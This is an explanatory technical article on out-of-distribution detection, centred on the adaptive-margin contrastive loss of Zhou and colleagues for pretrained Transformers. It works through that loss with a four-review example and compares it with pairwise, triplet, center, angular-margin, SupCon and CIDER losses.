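# Margin-based contrastive losses for out-of-distribution detection

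## What an out-of-distribution input is and why classifiers miss it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that come from somewhere other than its training data. Inputs that come from the classes and the kind of data in the training set are in-distribution (ID). The task matters most for classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list, because an ordinary classifier returns a class from that list whatever the input. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describe the aim as a model that can answer "I don't know", and add that most models in practical use cannot.

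Margin-based contrastive losses are one attempt to help classifiers detect out-of-distribution inputs. They train the network to represent examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes further apart.

The running example is a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. If someone sends it the question "What time does the last train to York leave?", it will still output one of those two labels, perhaps "positive, 88%", because it has no other possible output. The question expresses no opinion.

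### From a sentence to a percentage

A modern text classifier works in two stages. The first, and by far the larger, is usually a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of general text. It turns the sentence into an embedding, a vector $h$ of several hundred or more numbers. The embeddings of the training set form a cloud of points, with the positive reviews mostly in one region and the negative reviews mostly in another.

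The second stage is the final layer. For each class $k$ it holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it computes a single number, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. If a glowing review gets a logit of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 0.37, and the probabilities are about 95% and 5%.

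Training adjusts the weights in both stages to reduce the cross-entropy, which for one example is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. With the numbers above, the loss is about 0.05 if the review is positive and about 3 if it is negative. Because confident mistakes produce a large loss, training raises the logit of the correct class relative to the others. The formula has no term for inputs outside the list of classes, and the training data contains no such inputs.

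Suppose the train question now gets logits of −6 and −8, which are low enough to suggest that neither class fits. Softmax discards this information because it depends only on the difference between the logits, so it gives the same probabilities as it would for logits of 4 and 2, 88% and 12%. With two classes, the larger probability also can't fall below 50%, and an even split is what a good classifier should produce for a review that praises the acting and criticizes the script.

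Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, express the same problem as a conditional probability. A softmax classifier estimates the probability of a class *given that* the input is ID. Writing $d_{in}$ for that condition,

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

In one illustration, an input has a 10% chance of being in-distribution (ID) and a 9% chance of being both ID and a member of class $y$. The probability of class $y$ given that the input is ID is therefore 9%/10% = 90%. The classifier outputs this 90% but not the 10% chance that the input is ID.

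As inputs move away from the training data, a classifier's confidence can rise instead of falling toward equal probabilities for every class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually stays inside one unbounded region, where the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps growing, so the top softmax probability approaches 100%. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens for almost any starting input. The theorem does not directly explain the train question, because the proof requires inputs that can grow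 without limit, which pixel values cannot, and because a Transformer is not piecewise linear.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, the classifier gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

### Which inputs count as OOD

Hsu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Under semantic shift, the input's true class is not among the training classes, as with the train question. Under non-semantic shift, which many papers call covariate shift, the class is known but the source or form is new, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given a cartoon of a dog. A restaurant review shows non-semantic shift relative to the film reviews in SST-2, because it is still positive or negative.

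Whether a detector should flag the restaurant review depends on how well the classifier handles it. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained RoBERTa, a pretrained Transformer, on SST-2 and found that it was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews of businesses. A detector that rejected the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct predictions. But when they trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on a similar dataset from a different domain. Because of drops that large, some researchers want detectors to flag covariate shift too, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), though it describes semantic shift as the mainstream target. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for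 Pretrained Transformers*, whose margin-based loss is the main subject here, also define OOD by semantic shift, counting an input as OOD if its true class is not a training class.

Older results do not always fit this definition. For instance, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a film review classifier and counted reviews of other products as OOD.

Arora and colleagues also object to test inputs that belong to a different task, since people usually know what a system is for. They prefer cases like a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant. Their objection is fair for a person typing a timetable question into a sentiment classifier, but it is weaker when a company runs every incoming message through the classifier.

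Near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. For the sentiment classifier, the train question is far-OOD, while "The film runs for 112 minutes" is near-OOD because it is about a film but neither praises nor criticizes it. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines the two more precisely. Its near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, and its far-OOD sets add an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, near-OOD inputs are photographs of other objects, and far-OOD inputs include handwritten digits and textures.

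Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs are harder to tell apart when the list of classes is long. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection too varied to sort OOD sets into near and far by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder by construction on that benchmark, and the gap in detector performance between the two groups is not independent evidence about how closely each resembles the ImageNet classes.

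### Why detectors usually train without OOD examples

A sentiment classifier can be given a third class, "neither", for OOD inputs, but it is difficult to choose the training examples for that class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, point out that the supply of possible OOD inputs is unlimited, which makes retraining on them intractable. Hsu and colleagues add that any selection can bias what the model learns. For example, a classifier trained with a thousand timetable questions in its third class may well recognize another timetable question but may still label a recipe positive.

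The benchmark results of Zhang and colleagues support this. Training with outliers helped mainly when the OOD test images resembled the OOD training images. With CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, as the in-distribution training data, one such method had the best near-OOD result, and its training outliers were similar to one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, several methods that used no outliers did better. Zhang and colleagues also found that in the first version of the benchmark, the classes of the training outliers overlapped with those of the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

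Zhou and colleagues therefore adopt the stricter setting and train only on ID examples. The detector receives its first OOD input when it is already in use.

### Measuring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score reaches a threshold. Here a higher score always means the input is more likely to be OOD. The simplest score uses the classifier's existing softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline, which becomes $1 - \max_k p_k$ as an OOD score. If the classifier gives the train question an 88% probability of being positive, the score is 0.12.

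Since softmax is so often overconfident, this may look hopeless. But detection needs only the right *order*: OOD inputs can all receive high confidence, provided ID inputs receive higher confidence still. Suppose the sentiment classifier produces these scores:

- ten film reviews (ID): 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.38
- ten train questions (OOD): 0.06, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.43, 0.46, 0.49

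AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Pairing each of the ten questions (OOD) with each of the ten reviews (ID) gives 100 pairs. The question at 0.06 outscores five reviews, the one at 0.12 outscores seven, and the one at 0.18 outscores eight. The next three outscore nine each, and the last four outscore all ten. The question has the higher score in 87 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 87%. Random scoring would give 50% on average.

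FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only ten reviews, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so the threshold must be just above 0.38. Six of the ten questions score below that, so FPR95 is 60%. A change in one review's score can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the review at 0.38 had scored 0.23 instead, AUROC would rise only from 87% to 90%, while FPR95 would halve to 30%.

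Some papers swap the roles of ID and OOD inputs in the second measure. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report the share of *ID* inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and call it FAR95. With the scores above, the detector has to flag every input scoring 0.06 or higher to catch all ten questions. That includes five of the ten reviews, so the same detector gets 50% instead of 60%. Zhou and colleagues also use the name FAR95, but they mean the share of OOD inputs accepted, which is the definition used here. AUROC is the same under either convention.

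Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, although this matters a good deal in practice. If ten of 1,000 messages are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 60%, set to accept 95% of reviews, would catch four of the ten and wrongly flag about fifty reviews.

The baseline performed better than its crude design suggests. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the digit classifier's confidence averaged 91% on noise, but it still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90% because it was usually higher for real digits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) severely criticize the field in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* but still call the baseline highly competitive.

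Detection was weaker on text. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained several classifiers on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, and tested them on out-of-distribution text, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. Models without pretraining had a false-alarm rate close to 100% on those posts and were often more confident about them than about film reviews. Pretrained Transformers beat chance on every out-of-distribution set but did not cleanly separate those texts from the reviews.

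Zhou and colleagues tested a case very close to the running example. They trained a large RoBERTa model on SST-2 with ordinary cross-entropy and gave it factual questions from TREC, a dataset for question classification. The maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 91.8%, but its FPR95 was 61.3%, which means that a threshold that accepts 95% of the film reviews also accepts about three in five of the questions.

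Near-OOD text was harder to detect. For a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, the baseline's AUROC averaged 94.6% when the OOD inputs came from other datasets. It fell to 76.4% when Zhou and colleagues held one topic out of training and used its posts as the OOD inputs.

With margin-based contrastive losses, a detector can use an input's position in the embedding space, before softmax discards that information. During training, an extra loss term pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart until a margin separates them, so each class forms a tight cluster with empty space around it. The detector then uses a new embedding's distance from the nearest cluster as the OOD score. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the features that separate known classes will also help distinguish unknown inputs from known ones. If so, the train question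 should land in the empty space, far from both positive and negative reviews, even though softmax would still give it an 88% probability of being positive.

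## The margin loss: attraction within a class, repulsion between classes

The loss that Zhou and colleagues use comes from research on face verification, which means checking whether two photographs show the same person. A classifier with one output per person can't do this for anyone outside its training data. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun (2005), in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, instead trained a network to embed photographs so that those of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart. They hoped this would also work for people new to the network. In one test, they trained it on one collection of faces and 96 people from another, then tested it on the remaining 40 people in that second collection.

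### The pairwise loss

Such a network trains on pairs of examples. Chopra and colleagues warn that minimizing only the distance between photographs of the same person generally leads to a "catastrophic collapse", because the network can bring every distance to zero by computing the same embedding for every photograph. They therefore added a penalty for placing photographs of different people close together, which decreases smoothly as the distance grows.

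Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave the penalty a cutoff, the margin $m$. If $D$ is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two embeddings, the loss for the pair is

$$L = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}D^2 & \text{if the two examples are similar} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m - D)^2 & \text{if they are dissimilar} \end{cases}$$

With a margin of 2, a similar pair at distance 1 has a loss of 0.5. A dissimilar pair at distance 1 also has a loss of 0.5, and a dissimilar pair at distance 3 has none.

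Hadsell and colleagues compare the embeddings to masses joined by springs. The spring between two similar examples has a rest length of zero, so it pulls them together with a force that grows with the distance between them. The spring between two dissimilar examples pushes them apart while they are closer than $m$ and exerts no force beyond that.

The first experiment in "Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping" used 3,000 images of the handwritten digit 4 and 3,000 of the digit 9. Each image was paired as similar with its five nearest neighbors, regardless of class label. All other pairs counted as dissimilar, about 18 million of them against 30,000 similar ones. The trained network spread the digits fairly evenly over a two-dimensional map, ordered mainly by their slant. If class labels decide which pairs are similar, every 4 attracts every other 4 and no two 4s repel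 each other, so nothing in the loss keeps them spread out. OOD detectors use class labels for this reason, because they need tight clusters.

Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, applied the pairwise loss to OOD detection. They suspected that cross-entropy itself causes overconfidence, since softmax has to divide 100% of the probability among the known classes, so they dropped softmax and trained image networks with the pairwise loss and a fixed margin of 10. In their main comparison, they also trained on OOD images, such as photographs of house numbers when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set. A CIFAR-10 image and a house number counted as a dissimilar pair, which the loss pushed at least 10 apart. They left out pairs of two OOD images because the loss would have treated the outliers as one more class and gathered them into a cluster.

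A fixed margin has to suit the scale of the embeddings. If distances within a class are typically around 50, a margin of 10 has almost no effect. If they are around 0.1, meeting that margin requires a huge expansion of the embeddings. A pretrained Transformer's embeddings already have a scale before fine-tuning begins.

### The loss of Zhou, Liu and Chen

Zhou and colleagues compute the margin from the data. They keep the softmax classifier and add the contrastive loss to its training. In their slides, they argue that this should help with unknown inputs because, for any one training example, its own class can stand in for in-distribution data and the other classes for OOD data.

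Take a batch of $M$ training examples with embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_M$, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Every example serves once as the anchor. For anchor $i$, let $P(i)$ be its positives, the other examples of its class in the batch, and let $N(i)$ be its negatives, the examples of other classes. The attraction term is

$$L_{pos} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{\lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2}{|P(i)|}$$

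This is the anchor's average squared distance to its positives, added up over all anchors. The repulsion term is

$$L_{neg} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{n \in N(i)} \frac{\left(\xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\right)_+}{|N(i)|}$$

where $\xi$ is the margin and $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. A function of this shape is called a hinge. A negative whose squared distance from the anchor is below $\xi$ adds the shortfall to the loss, and a negative further away adds nothing. The full margin loss is

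$$L_{margin} = \frac{1}{dM}\left(L_{pos} + L_{neg}\right)$$

Dividing by $M$ averages the loss over anchors. A squared distance is a sum over $d$ coordinates, so dividing by $d$ keeps the loss from growing just because the embeddings have more dimensions.

The margin is the largest squared distance between any two examples of the same class in the batch:

$$\xi = \max_{i} \max_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2$$

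The repulsion term is therefore zero exactly when no two examples of different classes are closer together than the farthest-apart pair of the same class. This condition only compares distances with each other, so it doesn't depend on their scale. The margin shrinks as the classes tighten during training.

The network trains on the sum of two losses,

$$L = L_{ce} + \lambda L_{margin}$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the contrastive part.

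Other detectors for text have reused this loss with few changes. *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) applies it to a longer embedding that combines the sentence's vector with vectors for its verb and for the phrases that describe who did what to whom. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) adds artificial OOD sentences to each batch and treats them as one extra class. The attraction term then pulls the artificial outliers together, which Masana and colleagues deliberately avoided.

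### A batch of four reviews

Suppose a batch holds four film reviews with two-dimensional embeddings. The positive reviews, class A, are A1 at (0, 0) and A2 at (1, 0). The negative reviews, class B, are B1 at (2, 0) and B2 at (2, 2). The squared distances are:

- within class A: A1 to A2, 1
- within class B: B1 to B2, 4
- between the classes: A1 to B1, 4; A1 to B2, 8; A2 to B1, 1; A2 to B2, 5

The largest squared distance within a class is 4, so the margin is 4. Each review has only one positive, so the attraction term is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.

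Only A2 and B1 are closer than the margin allows, with a shortfall of 4 − 1 = 3. A1 and B1 are exactly at the margin, so they add nothing. When A2 is the anchor, its two negatives have shortfalls of 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The average is also 1.5 for B1 and is 0 for A1 and B2, so the repulsion term is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. With four reviews and two dimensions, the loss is (10 + 3)/(4 × 2) = 13/8 = 1.625.

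Gradient descent moves each point in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the margin held constant for the moment, the forces on the four reviews are:

| Review | Position | Attraction | Repulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| A2 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.75, 0) |
| B1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 1) |
| B2 | (2, 2) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

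A1 moves right, toward A2. A2 moves left, toward A1 and away from B1. B1 moves up toward B2 and slightly right, away from A2, while B2 moves straight down. If each point moves by a tenth of its total force, the margin falls from 4 to about 3.24 and the loss from 1.625 to about 1.25. In real training, the optimizer changes the network's weights, which limit how far the points can move.

The table treats the margin as a constant, but the margin is the distance between two embeddings, B1 and B2. Minimizing the formula as written therefore also pulls B1 and B2 together, since a smaller margin means less repulsion. Automatic differentiation software includes this effect unless the programmer blocks it. In the example, including it raises the vertical force on B1 and B2 from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the other forces unchanged. The most widely spread pair in the batch thus gets an extra pull proportional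 to the number of negatives within the margin.

Because the margin is a maximum, one unusual example can change it for the whole batch. If B2 were at (2, 4) instead of (2, 2), the margin would rise from 4 to 16 and the repulsion term from 3 to 27, even though B2 would be further from class A. A mislabeled example, such as a glowing review labeled negative, could have a similar effect. The widest "same-class" pair may then span both clusters, and the loss will push apart classes that are already well separated.

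A margin can also depend on the class. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), a paper on diagnosing machine faults, compares each example's distances to the two nearest class centers. The distance to the second-nearest center must exceed the distance to the nearest by a margin proportional to the spread of the example's own class, so a widely scattered class gets a wider margin than a compact one.

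### Why squaring the distance changes the repulsion

Hadsell and colleagues square the difference between the margin and the distance, $(m - D)^2$, while Zhou and colleagues subtract the squared distance from the margin, $\xi - D^2$. With $m = 2$ and $\xi = 4$, both versions stop pushing at a distance of 2. Inside that distance, the first pushes harder as the pair gets closer, while the second pushes less. The table gives the strength of the push, meaning how fast the loss for one pair falls as the distance grows, before any averaging.

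| Distance | Hadsell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

The older loss pushes two examples of different classes apart most strongly when they nearly coincide, and the push shrinks to zero at the margin. In the loss of Zhou and colleagues, the push is weakest when the examples nearly coincide, grows until they reach the margin, and then drops abruptly to zero.

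Chopra and colleagues had warned against squaring the distance in their own loss because the gradient vanishes as the distance approaches zero. This creates what they call a "dangerous plateau", where the network may fail to separate two different people whose embeddings nearly coincide. The risk is smaller for Zhou and colleagues because cross-entropy also separates the classes, even when their embeddings start close together.

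The two versions are easy to confuse. Caffe, a deep-learning library from the Berkeley group BAIR, first implemented the contrastive loss using the margin minus the squared distance, although the code was meant to follow Hadsell and colleagues. The developers later made the Hadsell form the default and kept the other as an option for reproducing older models.

Some evidence suggests that squaring can help in practice. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a test of margins between 0.1 and 1 in networks trained to separate harmless from malicious traffic. AUROC improved more smoothly across margins when the loss used squared distance terms. But this was a different loss, applied to a two-class problem, so the result is weak evidence about whether the plateau matters for Zhou and colleagues' loss.

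### Two kinds of collapse

The attraction term has no cutoff. If class B in the worked example were ten units further to the right, the repulsion term would be zero, but the attraction term would still be 10 and the loss 1.25. The network could reduce the loss further only by tightening the clusters.

The end point of this process is class collapse, in which all examples of a class have the same embedding. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines it as zero variance within the class. *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* (2020) notes that the pairwise contrastive loss reaches its minimum only when every class has collapsed to a point. The loss of Zhou and colleagues also can't be zero while any two examples of the same class are apart. They see this as an advantage. Their slides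 describe the aim as clusters that are "as compact as possible", and contrast this with the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which depends on relative similarity and, in their view, saturates too easily.

Complete collapse, in which all classes share one embedding, is a failure for any classifier, but whether the loss penalizes it depends on the margin. If all four reviews sit at the same point, every distance within a class is zero, so the adaptive margin and the repulsion term are also zero. The margin loss is then zero, its lowest possible value. With a margin fixed at 4, each of the four anchors would instead contribute 4 to the repulsion term, and the loss would be 16/8 = 2, higher than the original 1.625.

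With an adaptive margin, cross-entropy has to prevent complete collapse. If every review has the same embedding, the final layer must give every review the same probabilities. With two equally common classes, cross-entropy is then lowest when each class gets 50%, and that minimum is about 0.69. Two tight clusters in different places can bring both losses close to zero, so complete collapse is not the best solution overall. But it can still have a lower total loss than a poor solution. With $\lambda = 1$, the collapsed batch has a total loss of 0.69, while the original batch has a margin loss of 1.625 before adding any cross-entropy.

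Attraction does not directly pull different classes together. In the worked example, the attractions on A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, so the center of class A does not move, and the same is true of class B. If the points could move independently, they would settle into two separate dots. But all the embeddings come from the same network weights, and the network can reduce the margin loss simply by shrinking every embedding at once. Multiplying all coordinates by a factor $c$ multiplies every squared distance and the margin by $c^2$. The loss for the batch becomes $1.625c^2$, which is about 0.41 at half the size, although the classes overlap just as much relative to their width.

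Cross-entropy does little to oppose this kind of shrinking. When the embeddings halve in size, the final layer can double its weights and produce the same logits. The total loss therefore sets no minimum size for the embeddings, and something else has to limit the shrinking, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the end of training. A fixed margin would set a minimum distance between classes, but it would be another hyperparameter to choose.

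Even a fixed margin does not guarantee that a network will escape complete collapse. With squared distances, the repulsion between two examples is zero when they coincide exactly, so a fully collapsed network would receive no gradient from the margin loss. The collapsed state is unstable, though, because any small gap between the classes produces repulsion that widens it. *Preventing Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes (CLOP)* (2024) finds a more persistent form of collapse in InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss based on relative similarity. Solutions in which all embeddings are identical or lie on one line are local minima of InfoNCE, and the paper attributes this type of collapse mainly to repulsion that overshoots.

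### Triplet, center and angular-margin losses

Several other losses also aim for compact, well-separated classes, and some of them have a margin with a different meaning.

**Triplet loss** compares an anchor $a$ with one positive $p$ and one negative $n$ at a time:

$$L_{triplet} = \left(\lVert h_a - h_p \rVert^2 - \lVert h_a - h_n \rVert^2 + m\right)_+$$

Triplet loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least $m$. Attraction therefore stops when the classes are far enough apart. In the version of the worked example with class B ten units further right, a triplet loss with $m = 1$ would be zero for every triplet, while the margin loss of Zhou and colleagues would still be 1.25. The database company Qdrant explains in its guide to triplet loss that this allows some variation within a class. Triplet loss also penalizes complete collapse,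 since every triplet would then have a loss of $m$.

Hoffer and Ailon's *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) gives another reason for comparing distances this way, since whether two examples count as similar depends on the context. For example, a positive and a negative film review are similar when the other texts are questions about timetables, but not when the task is to sort reviews by sentiment. A pairwise loss requires each pair to be labeled similar or dissimilar, whereas a triplet only specifies which of two examples is closer to the anchor. Triplet loss has done well in face recognition, but according to *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026), researchers have studied it less often for OOD detection.

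**Center loss** has no repulsion term. It measures the distance from each example to a center $\mu_y$ for its class. The documentation of pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection, gives a general form with a radius inside which the loss is zero. With a radius of zero and squared distance, it becomes the original center loss:

$$L_{center} = \lVert h - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

If the centers in the worked example are the class averages, (0.5, 0) and (2, 1), the four losses are 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.5. Moving all of class B and its center onto class A would not change the total, so another loss, usually cross-entropy, has to separate the classes.

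The attraction term of Zhou and colleagues is closely related. For a class with $k$ examples in the batch, it equals $2k/(k-1)$ times the summed squared distance to the class average. With two examples per class the factor is 4, and 4 × 2.5 gives the attraction of 10 calculated earlier. The two losses therefore differ mainly in the repulsion term. A smaller difference is that Zhou and colleagues use only the examples in the current batch, with no stored center.

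**Angular-margin softmax** changes the cross-entropy loss itself. Wahd (2024), in *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tests several versions, including CosFace and ArcFace, both from face recognition. They rescale each embedding and each class's weight vector to length 1, so that only the angle $\theta_k$ between an embedding and the weight vector of class $k$ matters. For an example of class $y$, the CosFace loss is

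$$L_{CosFace} = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. Subtracting $m$ handicaps the correct class during training. Suppose a positive review has a cosine of 0.8 with the positive class and 0.3 with the negative class, and $s$ is 10. Without a margin, the probability of the correct class is about 99.3% and the loss is close to zero. With a margin of 0.35, the probability drops to about 82% and the loss rises to 0.20, so training keeps turning the embedding toward its class even though the classifier was already right.

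ArcFace adds the margin to the angle before taking the cosine:

$$L_{ArcFace} = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

The margin in ArcFace is a fixed angle, while in CosFace it is a fixed difference between cosines. Both losses compare an example with the weight vectors of the classes, whereas Zhou and colleagues compare it with the other examples in the batch. Both also rescale the embeddings, so the network can't reduce either loss by shrinking them. For detection, Wahd takes the largest cosine between an input's embedding and any class weight vector, and flags the input as OOD if that cosine is too low.

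## Losses based on relative similarity and class prototypes

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla et al., 2020) introduced the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon). Like the angular-margin losses, SupCon compares cosines, but it computes them between the examples in a batch. Several of the best-known contrastive OOD detectors for images use it.

### The supervised contrastive loss

SupCon first divides every embedding by its length, $z_i = h_i / \lVert h_i \rVert$, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With anchors and positives defined as before, the loss is

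$$L_{SupCon} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax over all the other examples in the batch, and it is large when the positive $p$ is more similar to the anchor than the rest are. The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed positive number that controls how strongly the fraction depends on differences in similarity, and halving it has the same effect as doubling every cosine similarity.

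As with CosFace and ArcFace, shrinking the embeddings doesn't reduce the loss. Complete collapse is also penalized. If all four reviews in the earlier batch had the same embedding, each anchor's single positive would have a probability of 1/3, for a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ per anchor.

Zhou and colleagues' complaint about SupCon, that it saturates too easily, follows from the softmax. Suppose an anchor has one positive at a cosine of 0.9 and one negative at a cosine of 0. The negative's share of the softmax is

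$$q = \frac{e^{0/\tau}}{e^{0.9/\tau} + e^{0/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.9/\tau}}$$

The loss falls at a rate of $q/\tau$ as the negative's cosine decreases, and at the same rate as the positive's cosine increases, so $q$ determines how strongly training moves both examples. If the two examples were equally similar to the anchor, $q$ would be 0.5. Here it is about 0.047 at a temperature of 0.3 and about 0.0001 at 0.1. Training has almost stopped moving either example, even though the negative is only at a right angle to the anchor and, with two classes, could move to the opposite side of the sphere.

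The margin loss would not push this negative away either. On the unit sphere, the squared distance between two points is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the positive is at a squared distance of 0.2 from the anchor and the negative is at 2, well outside the adaptive margin of 0.2. The margin loss would still pull the positive toward the anchor because its attraction has no cutoff, whereas in SupCon the attraction fades along with the repulsion.

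How quickly SupCon saturates depends on the number of classes. In a two-class batch, positives and negatives are about equally common, so the figures above roughly hold. With 100 equally common classes, there are about 99 negatives for every positive. If the negatives all have a cosine of 0, their combined share is about 83% at a temperature of 0.3 and 1.2% at 0.1. Sentiment classification is a hard case for SupCon because it has two classes.

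This may help explain why the evidence from text is mixed. *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that a supervised contrastive loss helped dialog systems detect unknown intents, or purposes of users' requests, on two public datasets. Zhou and colleagues found little gain from SupCon when they compared losses on a pretrained Transformer. Dialog systems usually distinguish many intents, while Zhou and colleagues' tasks included two-class sentiment. Zeng and colleagues also added adversarial augmentation, which alters an example's internal representation to create another version for the loss to compare, and this may account for part of their improvement.

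### CIDER: compactness and dispersion

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that SupCon separates classes well enough to classify known inputs but not well enough to detect unknown ones. Its method, CIDER, compares each example with class prototypes instead of other examples. The prototype $\mu_c$ is a unit vector that follows a running average of the embeddings of class $c$.

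CIDER has two losses. With $C$ classes, the compactness loss for a batch is

$$L_{comp} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_i \cdot \mu_c/\tau}}$$

CIDER's compactness loss is the CosFace loss with a margin of zero, prototypes in place of weight vectors, and $1/\tau$ in place of the scaling factor $s$. CIDER's default temperature of 0.1 corresponds to $s = 10$, the value in the CosFace example, where the loss without a margin was already close to zero. The compactness loss therefore shrinks toward zero much as the SupCon loss does.

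Ming and colleagues derive the compactness loss from a statistical model in which each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution with concentration $1/\tau$. This distribution is the counterpart of a round Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. Minimizing the loss maximizes the probability of the correct labels under that model.

The dispersion loss involves only the prototypes:

$$L_{dis} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\mu_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau}\right)$$

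This loss has no margin and, unlike SupCon, it does not saturate. The force between prototype $i$ and another prototype is proportional to the other prototype's share of the inner sum, and these shares add up to 1 however far apart the classes are. At a low temperature, most of the force acts between close neighbors. For example, at a temperature of 0.1, if the dog prototype has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the cat prototype and eight other prototypes have a similarity of 0 to it, the dog prototype accounts for about 95% of the force on the cat prototype.

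The total loss is $L_{dis} + \lambda_c L_{comp}$. By default $\lambda_c$ is 2, which makes the two parts similar in size when training begins.

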